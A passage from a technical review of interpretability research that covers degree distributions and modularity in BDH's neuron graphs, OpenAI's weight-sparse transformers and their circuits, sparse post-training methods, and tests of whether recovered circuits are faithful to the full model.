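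Many heavy-tailed distributions look like this on a plot without being power laws. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) fitted power laws to nearly 1,000 network data sets and compared them with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution. It found the strongest evidence of scale-free structure in 4% of the data sets and the weakest in 52%. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) argues that real networks should not be required to follow a pure power law. Under its looser definition, 24% of the directed networks it examined had power-law degrees in both directions, and 82% had them in at least one. Much of this dispute is about definitions, but both sides used formal statistical methods. The BDH paper plots the degrees but reports no such analysis, so its evidence supports the term "heavy-tailed" but not yet "scale-free".

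Even a real heavy tail may come from the threshold. Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, studied a model in which every pair of nodes gets a normally distributed score

W_ij = √(1−2ρ)·Y_ij + √ρ·(Z_i + Z_j),

where Y_ij is random noise for the pair, Z_i and Z_j are random values for the two nodes, and ρ is the correlation between pairs that share a node. Pairs with a score above a threshold get an edge. Nothing in the scores is heavy-tailed, but the degrees can be.

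The effect is large even at a low correlation. With BDH's 8,192 nodes, a threshold that keeps 0.07% of pairs, and ρ = 0.1, a node with an average value of Z has about 3 edges. A node two standard deviations above the average has about 28, and one three standard deviations above has about 73. Small differences between nodes produce large differences in degree because the threshold keeps only the extreme scores. *Universal power laws in the threshold network model* (2009) derives power laws in the upper tail from a related model, in which each node has its own random weight.

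The same could easily happen in BDH. A neuron with larger weights than its neighbors will have more entries above 1.2. In the state graph, a neuron that is active more often will build up more strong synapses. The similarity between the two patterns is therefore weak evidence of a common underlying organization. Thresholding may not be the whole explanation, though. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) notes that in some data the nodes' total connection strengths are uneven even without a threshold, although the distribution has a lighter tail. Counting degrees in the random matrix products already used as a baseline for modularity would help show how much the threshold contributes in BDH.

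This objection applies less to BDH's modularity. The networks Cantwell and colleagues studied had heavy-tailed degrees, many triangles and short paths, but no community structure. Thresholding correlated noise is therefore a plausible explanation for BDH's few highly connected neurons, but a much less plausible one for its clusters.

### Clusters and functions

Pathway describes the clusters as modules that allow specialized components to emerge. Such modules would help an inspector, who could look for the one that handles French or numbers. But Q depends only on the connections, and two sets of experiments on small networks show that connections are a poor guide to function.

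Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half saw one handwritten digit, and the network had to output one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or even. The halves could therefore specialize in their own digit and tell each other only whether it was odd. The researchers varied the share p of possible connections between the halves, which gives

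Q = ½·(1 − p)/(1 + p),

with a maximum of 0.5. They then measured specialization in three ways, for example by retraining only a half's output weights and testing how well it could identify each digit.

By two of the three measures, the halves began to specialize only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between them in each direction. By the third measure, specialization increased substantially only above about 0.4. A Q of 0.35, about the same as for the two triangles, was compatible with little or no specialization. These were small recurrent networks whose halves the researchers had laid out in advance, so the exact numbers don't apply to BDH. Clusters that form during training may also be more closely tied to function than predefined halves. Still, a network can evidently have a clearly modular graph even when its modules all do much the same thing.

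The opposite also happens. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations, in which removing one part of a network impairs task A but not task B, and removing another part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. For this pair of tasks, they scored how cleanly ablation separated the two, with 0 meaning no separation:

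| Activation function | Neurons specialized for one task | Ablating neurons | Ablating after a rotation | Ablating after a more general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 74% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 30% | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two tasks used partly separate mechanisms, but these were spread over the same neurons, so no grouping of neurons in a graph would have revealed the separation. The softplus result is more encouraging for BDH, which uses ReLU, because it suggests that functions in such networks often correspond to groups of neurons. Kosowski and colleagues didn't run this kind of test on their clusters. In a translation model, they could remove one cluster at a time and check whether some removals damage Spanish but not French, and others the reverse.

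The researchers did test a model whose parts had known origins. They trained an English–Spanish model, continued training one copy on French and another on Portuguese, and then placed the neurons of both copies side by side in a model twice the size. Without further training, the merged model translated into English almost as well as the separate copies, with a loss of 0.40 from French (0.36 for the French copy) and 0.39 from Portuguese (0.34 for the Portuguese copy). When translating from English, it mixed the languages, and its loss into French was 0.77, compared with 0.31 for the French copy. Pathway cites such merging as a benefit of BDH's modularity, but the experiment doesn't show what the clusters in G do, because the modules here are two halves that the researchers joined by hand.

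### Edges near the cut-off

Rotating the middle space leaves G unchanged, but rescaling a neuron changes it. Doubling a neuron's row in the second decoder, D_y, doubles its activation in y. Halving its column in E then cancels the change exactly, so the model's outputs stay the same for every text. But this halves the weight of every edge leaving the neuron, so an edge of 2.0 drops to 1.0 and disappears from a graph cut at 1.2. The neuron's synapses in the rebuilt σ double, which can add edges to the state graph. Adding the same number to all 256 entries of a neuron's column in E also changes its edges but not the outputs, because the model subtracts the average.

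In practice, the scales are probably not arbitrary, because training included weight decay, which discourages large weights and so tends to keep the two lists at comparable sizes. But the example shows that a weight alone doesn't measure influence. An edge of 1.5 from a neuron that is typically active at 0.1 contributes 0.15, while an edge of 0.6 from one that is typically active at 2 contributes 1.2, yet only the first appears in the graph. Subtracting the average from each column of E, then multiplying each edge by the average activation of its sending neuron, would remove both ambiguities. The BDH paper describes neither step.

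Graphs built from activations can also change with the random seed used in fine-tuning. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (October 2026), Chen, Le and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes such a graph for Qwen3-1.7B. They used sparse autoencoder features in two layers as nodes. They weighted each edge by the average product of its two features' activations over 500 texts, counting only the largest products for each text, and kept the 10,000 strongest edges. Fine-tuning replaced about 300 of these edges, but about 180 differed between two models fine-tuned with different random seeds but otherwise identically.

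Rebuilding the same model's graph on the same type of GPU gave an identical result, but using a different type changed the graph about as much as a new seed did. Chen and colleagues withdrew one of their findings for this reason. They had concluded that the effect of a second training method grew with the number of training steps, but the trend disappeared once they built all the graphs on one type of GPU.

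A missing edge didn't necessarily mean a missing mechanism either. Fine-tuning removed many edges that led to one highly connected feature, but ablating the features at the other end of those edges still affected it at least as strongly as in the original model. The features had only become active together less often or less strongly.

These results apply more to BDH's state graph than to its weight graph, because the state graph also depends on activations and the choice of text. The weight graph comes from multiplying two saved matrices, so different hardware should flip only entries extremely close to 1.2. Retraining is a greater concern for both graphs. The same number of blocks fit the expected pattern in all five BDH models, but the paper doesn't compare the models' individual edges or clusters. Comparing them would require matching up the neurons first, because a new seed gives them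 a different order and perhaps different roles.

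## Sparse weights and the circuits extracted from them

If training forces most of a model's weights to exactly zero, the remaining weights form the graph, without the cut-off that BDH needed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers this way on Python code. They could trace a few simple behaviors through the model connection by connection. Most of their circuits are much larger than these, though, and the models need far more computing power than ordinary ones.

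### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which the paper calls channels. In each training step, the optimizer updates the weights as usual. The training program then keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero.

After each update, the program keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its four weights and an update produces 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, they become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The optimizer continues to update the zeroed weights, but one can return only if a single update makes its magnitude larger than that of the smallest surviving weight. This makes new connections hard to try out late in training. Training therefore starts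 with all weights allowed to be nonzero and steadily lowers the share that survives over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives.

The program is also designed to leave every neuron at least four non-zero weights, because neurons without connections are useless. Gao and colleagues suspect that this rule preserves some irrelevant neurons and makes randomly chosen ones look less readable.

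Activations are only mildly sparse. About a quarter of them are non-zero, a far larger share than in the Sparse Transformer. One matrix is fully dense, with an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million in total. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the token before it. This matrix is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

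### Pruning the model for one task

Even in a sparse model, most connections play no part in a given behavior. To isolate the relevant ones, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must choose between "]" and "]]" to close a list. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

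They then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, one coordinate of a query, key or value, or the point at which a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Nodes are therefore smaller than layers or attention heads. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

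The search gives every node a switch and adjusts the switches to minimize

task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

where c sets the price of a node. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training text. Each switch has one setting for all prompts and all token positions, so the circuit has to work for the whole task and not just for one example. The researchers usually accepted a circuit once its task loss reached 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They also rescaled the pruned model's final scores, a step they are unsure is justified.

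The researchers considered replacing activations with ones from a paired prompt instead of averages. Circuits found this way scored better but were less complete, because the two prompts in a pair often share some information, such as a variable's name. Swapping activations between them leaves that information in place, so the search would miss the part of the circuit that carries it.

### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

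In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges after the search and some further trimming by hand. Gao and colleagues label each channel and neuron in their diagram with its number. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later confirmed which of the two neurons responds to which mark.

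| From | To | What the connection carries |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 207 | Neuron 863 | An opening double mark |
| Channel 205 | Neuron 2790 | An opening single mark |
| Neuron 863 | Channel 985 | Some quotation mark is here |
| Neuron 2790 | Channel 985 | Some quotation mark is here |
| Neuron 863 | Channel 460 | The mark is double (positive) |
| Neuron 2790 | Channel 460 | The mark is single (negative) |
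| Channel 985 | Key of head 82 | Where to look |
| Channel 460 | Value of head 82 | What to copy |
| Value of head 82 | Channel 83 | The type of mark, at the current token |

Both neurons are in the first MLP. With all nonzero magnitudes simplified to 1, an opening double quotation mark sets both channel 985 and channel 460 to 1, an opening single quotation mark sets channel 985 to 1 and channel 460 to −1, and an ordinary word leaves both at 0.

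At the end of the string, head 82 in a later attention layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The query is roughly constant across tokens, and the key is large only at the opening quotation mark, so the head attends mainly to that token. It copies that token's value, 1 or −1, into channel 83 of the current token. A positive number in this channel favors a closing double quote, and a negative number favors a single quote.

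To test the claim that the query is constant, the researchers fixed it at one value across ordinary training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting the query to zero, so the constant accounts for about 82% of the query's effect on the loss. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that the circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and that the model fails at the task without the circuit's few connections.

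This circuit includes the attention step, which the "eat" circuit in the Sparse Transformer left out. It is also fairly self-contained. The two neurons and the head's query-key and value channels have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses nine, leaving 32 for other purposes. Across the whole training text, channel 83 receives positive values inside double-quoted strings, negative values inside single-quoted strings, and values near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this example because it is so clean, and they say that not every node is as clean.

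### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

The circuit for closing lists is messier, but it allowed a stronger test. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A high average makes a later head predict "]]", which closes a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly.

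The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets, so Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes. If a short comment with a stray bracket comes before the flat list, there are two brackets in, say, 12 tokens. The average rises to 0.17, and the model should wrongly choose "]]". If the nested list is very long, with two brackets in 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly choose "]". The unpruned model made both mistakes. Ordinary dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

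These predictions are better evidence than the small size of the circuit, because they concern inputs that weren't used to find it. But the researchers had to simplify the circuit a good deal by hand. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections, and sometimes rescaled what remained to compensate. They expect this circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

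### Circuit size and capability

To find out whether sparse weights make circuits smaller, the researchers pruned a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

Part of this difference probably comes from counting edges. The search removes nodes, not individual edges, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. If 50 nodes feed into 50 others, a dense model has 2,500 edges between them, while a model that keeps 1% of its weights might have 25. Edge counting doesn't explain the whole advantage, though. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models, although he doubts that these circuits match what the full model does.

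The nine-edge circuit is also much smaller than average. Gao and colleagues' plot comparing models of different sizes shows average circuit sizes of very roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

The same plot shows the trade-off between capability and readability. The models have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million non-zero weights. When the researchers kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, circuits shrank but predictions became worse. When they kept the number of non-zero weights fixed and made the model wider, circuits shrank and predictions improved. Each neuron in a wider model has fewer non-zero weights on average. A million non-zero weights average 100 per neuron across 10,000 neurons, but only ten across 100,000. A wider model also has more possible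 places for its connections. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

A circuit is also easier to describe if each node can be reduced to two values, on and off. The researchers tested this and found that it generally worked better in wider models, but also in models with more non-zero weights. Setting more weights to zero therefore makes circuits smaller but tends to make the strength of each activation matter more. In complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

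### Cost and the limit on size

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, which scattered non-zero weights don't form. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that handle blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also has to compute gradients for the zeroed weights, because any of them might become non-zero again, so the zeros save little work.

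Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't close it, because the chips would need extra space to route each weight individually. The researchers consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also reports difficulty in scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the model interpretable, and its 2026 conference version still lists this as a challenge. The released model behind the list-closing circuit has about 0.4 billion weights according to OpenAI's model page, but most of these are zero. Leo Gao, writing as leogao (2025) on the AI Alignment Forum, says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Even that is a long way off. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asks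 how the method could extend to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

Even if frontier models remain dense, a sparse model might help to explain them. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model to follow an existing dense one step by step. Before each attention step and each MLP, a "bridge" translates between the two models' activations, using an encoder to map the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and a decoder to map them back.

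Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training uses three further terms:

- Each model's translated activations should match the other model's real ones.
- If the computation starts in the dense model and crosses a bridge, the sparse model should finish it with the same prediction that the dense model would have made.
- The same should hold for a computation that starts in the sparse model and ends in the dense one.

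The researchers tested bridges on a dense model with four layers. They gave the sparse and dense models a string that opened with a double quote and found the sparse model's channel for quote type. They then calculated how this channel would differ for a single quote, translated the difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's predictions shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

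This shows that a readable channel in one model can control a related representation in another, but not that the dense model computes its answer through the same circuit. The results, which the researchers describe as preliminary, cover two hand-picked channels in a very small model. Using a bridge also makes the method post-hoc, because people inspect a second model trained to imitate the first. The researchers note that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. They suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of behavior, such as deception. This would take much less compute than covering everything a frontier model does.

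### Making a trained model sparse

Other researchers have since tried to add sparse connections to dense models directly. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ A·B. Each coordinate between A and B becomes a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

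They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, then trained the remaining non-zero weights a little more. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same 26.77 million non-zero weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45). It needed 20.6 million training tokens instead of 2.9 billion, not counting GPT-2's original training data. On two of four tasks, its circuits were similar in size to those of the model trained from scratch. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, so those circuits were evidently incomplete.

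This method needs far fewer resources, but the two methods are not yet equivalent. In both models compared here, about 68% of the weights are zero, far less than the 99.9% in the sparsest OpenAI models. Yan and colleagues also warn that a unit with few connections can still have several meanings. Their largest model was Qwen3.5-27B, in which they replaced only one matrix.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, leave the weights dense and remove links between tokens. They add a gate to every pair of tokens in each attention head, then continue training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss below a fixed target. OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% of its links with a loss target of 2.29, up slightly from the original 2.25. GPT-2 kept 0.22%, or fewer than ten links per head in a text of 64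 tokens. Circuits for specific tasks then needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The remaining links differ from text to text, so the method doesn't give a fixed graph. But it addresses attention, which most work on readable neurons leaves out, and it works on a much larger model than weight-sparse training has reached.

### Describing a single weight

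A circuit explains what a connection does in one task, but the same connection may do something else in other texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore asked whether a short description could cover everything a single weight does. They sampled non-zero weights from the MLPs of four models and tested each the same way.

They first set the weight to zero and measured how much the model's prediction changed at every token of a large text. They then gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens on either side. Gemini wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One rule is true when the current token is "import" or "from".

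To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule is true, and then everywhere except where it is false. Suppose that removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule is true cuts the increase to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule is false leaves an increase of 0.0009, the remaining positions recover 10%. The score is the smaller of the first share and one minus the second:

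score = min(0.9, 1 − 0.1) = 0.9.

A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes rules that are always true, which would recover everything without explaining the weight.

With 100 attempts, one rule may fit by luck, so the researchers split the text into 12 parts. They used one part to write and choose the rule, and tested it on the others. In the strictest test, the rule's average score over ten new parts had to be reliably high.

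| Model | Passes on the same text | Passes on one new part | Passes the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (web text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because those models share the same design and training text. In those rows, sparse training raised the share of describable weights about sixfold in the strictest test. The gap between the first and last rows could partly reflect the difference between Python and web text. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the third column. The later abstract gives 12–31% for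 sparse models, which matches no column, so the results of the strictest test are the safest to cite.

Dense models may also do badly because each of their weights has so little effect, and a description of a tiny effect is hard to confirm. They have hardly any weights whose removal raises the loss by at least 0.0001. In the sparse models, about a quarter of such weights passed the strictest test. However, the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

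Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which need none. If 99% of a model's weights are zero, explaining only 15% of the rest brings the total to 99.15%.

Some of that 85% may have a clear role that the rules can't express. Most rules use only the current token or its neighbors. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When rules could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Letting rules refer back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Rules would still miss a role that depends on a whole paragraph, or on whether a word refers to a person. The results also depend on which language model is used to find the rules. Stronger ones found passing rules for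 up to about 30 percentage points more weights, but the sparse models stayed ahead whichever one was used.

Individual weights can also reveal more detail than the neuron they feed. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers in general, but some of its nine non-zero input weights matter mainly for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The two connections that feed the quotation-mark neurons in the string-closing circuit score 0.99 and 0.98, so they have much the same role outside that task. Another input to the single-mark neuron scores only 0.34. As with AutoInterp, even a perfect score covers only when a weight matters, not which next tokens it makes more likely.

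## Faithfulness of a recovered circuit

The circuits from weight-sparse models are appealing because they are small and easy to follow, but a circuit can be both and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the intact model computes. A replication of the weight-sparse results found that searching for the smallest circuit can favor unfaithful ones. Stricter tests catch many of these errors, but using them tends to produce much larger circuits. Most of the readings described so far haven't been tested this strictly.

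### Small, understandable and wrong

A model might complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". One circuit that could produce this answer outputs the pronoun that fits Leo, the person named first. Another outputs the pronoun that doesn't fit Mia, the person named second. Both circuits are small and easy to understand. They give the same answer whenever the two people differ in gender, so no test on such sentences can distinguish them. If Samuel replaces Mia, the first circuit still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

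Judging a circuit's faithfulness requires comparing both its intermediate steps and its answers with the model's, whereas a person can judge its size and clarity from the circuit alone. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows why the intermediate steps matter, using a small logical model with a known mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gives the same outputs but hides the intermediate steps.

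Models with readable units of their own avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose which units belong to the circuit.

### Deletions that cancel

A circuit can match the full model on the input used to find it and still omit nodes that matter, if their effects cancel on that input. Suppose three nodes contribute 1, 5 and −5 to a word's score, for a total of 1. Deleting the last two leaves the score at 1, so a circuit with only the first node looks perfect. On another input, the same nodes contribute 1, 5 and −1, so the full model gives 5 while the circuit still gives 1.

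Deleting one node at a time would have revealed the problem. On the original input, the total falls to −4 without the 5 and rises to 6 without the −5. Pruning instead deletes thousands of nodes together and keeps the selection with the best score. With so many nodes to choose from, it can easily find groups whose effects cancel in a way that improves the score. A researcher replying to Drori's post on the replication argues that this makes it possible to get almost any result from a large network with very few nodes. The researcher also suspects, but hasn't checked, that the problem affects recent work on neurons in ordinary models.

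### The replication

Drori carried out the replication in a fellowship program at Anthropic and described it in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and in the other three the share of non-zero weights ranged from 1 in 64 to 1 in 500. He then pruned them for three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence opening with one name
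- choosing "him" or "her" in sentences like the one about Leo and Mia
- ending a sentence with a question mark or a period.

Drori mostly reproduced the main result of Gao and colleagues. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several mismatches when comparing them with the unpruned models.

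He first pruned a model for a nonsense task: continuing a sentence about a woman with "when" and one about a man with "is", as in "when rita went to the woods, when". About 30 nodes achieved an accuracy above 95%. The ordinary version of the task took about 10 nodes, so the real behavior was at least easier to find. But the intact model presumably has no mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning built one from parts that do something else. At least in this setting, a 30-node circuit that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the model works that way.

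Some nodes also changed their meaning. One node had negative activations on female names in the pruned model but positive activations on male names in the unpruned model. Another node separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the unpruned model didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Someone who labeled these nodes from the pruned model would have described their role in the unpruned model incorrectly.

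A third mismatch involved an attention head that, in the unpruned model, attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contained no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. It still passed on the right information because its remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and barely active elsewhere. The circuit therefore gave the correct pronoun but left out how the model finds the name.

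The clearest failure came from the sentences with two names. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people differ in gender, and repeated this 100 times with different random starting points. He kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss and tested them on sentences in which both people have the same gender, which the unpruned model gets right 81% of the time. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong, as expected if they chose the opposite of the second person's gender. The unpruned model can't be relying on that rule alone, or it would fail on these sentences too.

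The runs differed only in their random starting masks and data order, yet they produced circuits that behave very differently on new sentences. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a related situation, "strong circuit non-uniqueness", in which two circuits with little overlap both preserve a model's performance on a task. A good score then can't show which circuit, if either, describes the model.

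Drori is careful about what follows. His results fault the pruning method and say little about whether weight-sparse training is promising. They also don't show that the published circuits for closing strings and lists are wrong. His models were smaller, they were trained on stories instead of Python, and he replaced deleted activations with zero where Gao and colleagues used averages. He chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even matching a pronoun to one name took about 100 nodes. (A reply to the post reports the opposite experience, with averages generally giving the smaller circuits.)

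### How normalization helps a small circuit

Part of the problem may come from the layer normalization that rescales the residual stream just before the model scores the next token. Pruning removes most of what nodes write to the stream, so the stream shrinks and the rescaling enlarges what is left.

Suppose the full stream has a component of 2 in the direction of the correct word, summed from many nodes, and a component of 10 in other directions. Its length is about 10.2, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the correct word's component to 2/10.2, or about 0.20. A pruned circuit might keep only 0.2 in the correct direction and 0.4 in the others. The length is then about 0.45, so rescaling increases the correct word's component to about 0.45. After rescaling, this component is more than twice as large in the circuit as in the full model, even though the circuit keeps only a tenth of the original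 evidence for the word.

Freezing the normalization prevents this. Researchers run the intact model, save the number it divides by, and reuse it in the pruned model. In the example, the correct word would get 0.2/10.2, or about 0.02, so the circuit would need more nodes to reach the same score. Drori found that the stream does shrink after pruning and that freezing the normalization makes circuits much larger at a given loss.

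But larger circuits were not always more faithful. On the same-gender sentences, freezing helped circuits from a model with a residual stream of 3,072 numbers but hurt those from a model with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each combination of model and task and reused them in all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. He still considers freezing the right approach in principle, but it doesn't solve the whole problem.

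### Random and adversarial ablation

Ordinary ablation tests a circuit by deleting everything else in the model at once. A stricter test also requires the circuit to work when any subset of the other parts is deleted. If those parts are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which of them are deleted.

In the earlier example, let u and v be the shares of the two extra terms that remain:

output = 1 + 5u − 5v.

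Deleting both gives u = v = 0 and an output of 1. Random ablation draws u and v between 0 and 1. The average output is still 1, although single draws typically differ from that by about 2. Adversarial ablation searches for the values that change the output most. The output is 6 with u = 1 and v = 0, and −4 with u = 0 and v = 1, which makes the cancellation obvious.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied both methods to an ordinary dense model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. On average, they estimated that about 205 of these parts matter for any one token. They then searched for the parts behind particular predictions. After "The princess lost", for instance, the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.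 Two searches, one without and one with adversarial ablation, gave these results:

| Search | Parts kept | "her" with all others deleted | With others randomly weakened | Under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. One path carries the information that the princess is female, and another favors a pronoun in response to the verb "lost". Both paths are also among the strongest in the larger circuit, so the account is partly right. But the six-part circuit leaves out nearly everything that keeps the model from predicting other words. Its faithfulness ratio F of 0.895/0.586, or 1.53, is a warning sign, because it means the circuit is more confident than the model it is meant to explain.

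Only the adversarial test showed how much was missing from the circuit, which passes several easier tests. It survives random ablation, and it still predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". Removing just one of its parts from the intact model changes the top prediction to "his", so the circuit also contains something this prediction depends on.

Deleting everything outside a circuit can make an essential layer look unnecessary. After "< u , v", the intact model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, which falls to 0.015 without the outputs of one attention layer at the last token. Braun and colleagues removed the same outputs from a 158-part circuit for this prediction. When they deleted all parts outside the circuit, the probability stayed at about 1. When they used adversarial ablation instead, it fell to 0.021.

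This makes the circuit much harder to read. Braun and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150 parts of the princess circuit, which still lost some accuracy under attack. Their decomposition of the whole model is also imperfect. Running only the parts judged necessary for each token raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training.

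It is also unclear how strong the adversary should be. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant parts each contribute 0.01 with a random sign. They typically add up to about 1, but an adversary that keeps only the positive half gets 50. A strong enough adversary can therefore make a good explanation fail by adding up small effects that would normally mostly cancel. In the full decomposition, the difference from the intact model's predictions grew from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 40.2 after 320 (0 means identical predictions). Braun and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the kinds of ablation that researchers plan to use. The researcher who replied to Drori recommends forcing the adversary to make the same choice for every text in a batch, so that it can't exploit the noise in each text separately.

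### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests an explanation by replacing activations with ones from other real texts. Gao and colleagues describe two requirements. First, activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable. If a neuron above some threshold means "this variable holds a string", any other value above the threshold should work just as well. Second, a node outside the circuit must be replaceable with any value it takes on the training text, not just its average.

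The second requirement can expose cancellations that are missed when nodes are replaced with their averages. Suppose one irrelevant-looking node always contributes 5, while another contributes −9 on half of all texts and −1 on the rest, for an average of −5. Replacing both with their averages adds zero, so a circuit that contributes 1 still gives 1. Replacing them with values from real texts gives either 1 + 5 − 9 = −3 or 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, so the circuit fails.

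Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. On some tasks, they could reduce each node to two values without much harm, which is close to the first requirement, but on others they couldn't. In their early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than average ablation. Causal scrubbing therefore has the same main drawback as adversarial ablation, since circuits that pass would probably have to be larger or come with more detailed explanations.

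They still defend average ablation as a reasonable compromise, because putting a model into an unusual state should hurt its performance far more often than help it. Average ablation is therefore unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. As a further check, they deleted each circuit from the intact model, and performance on the task collapsed.

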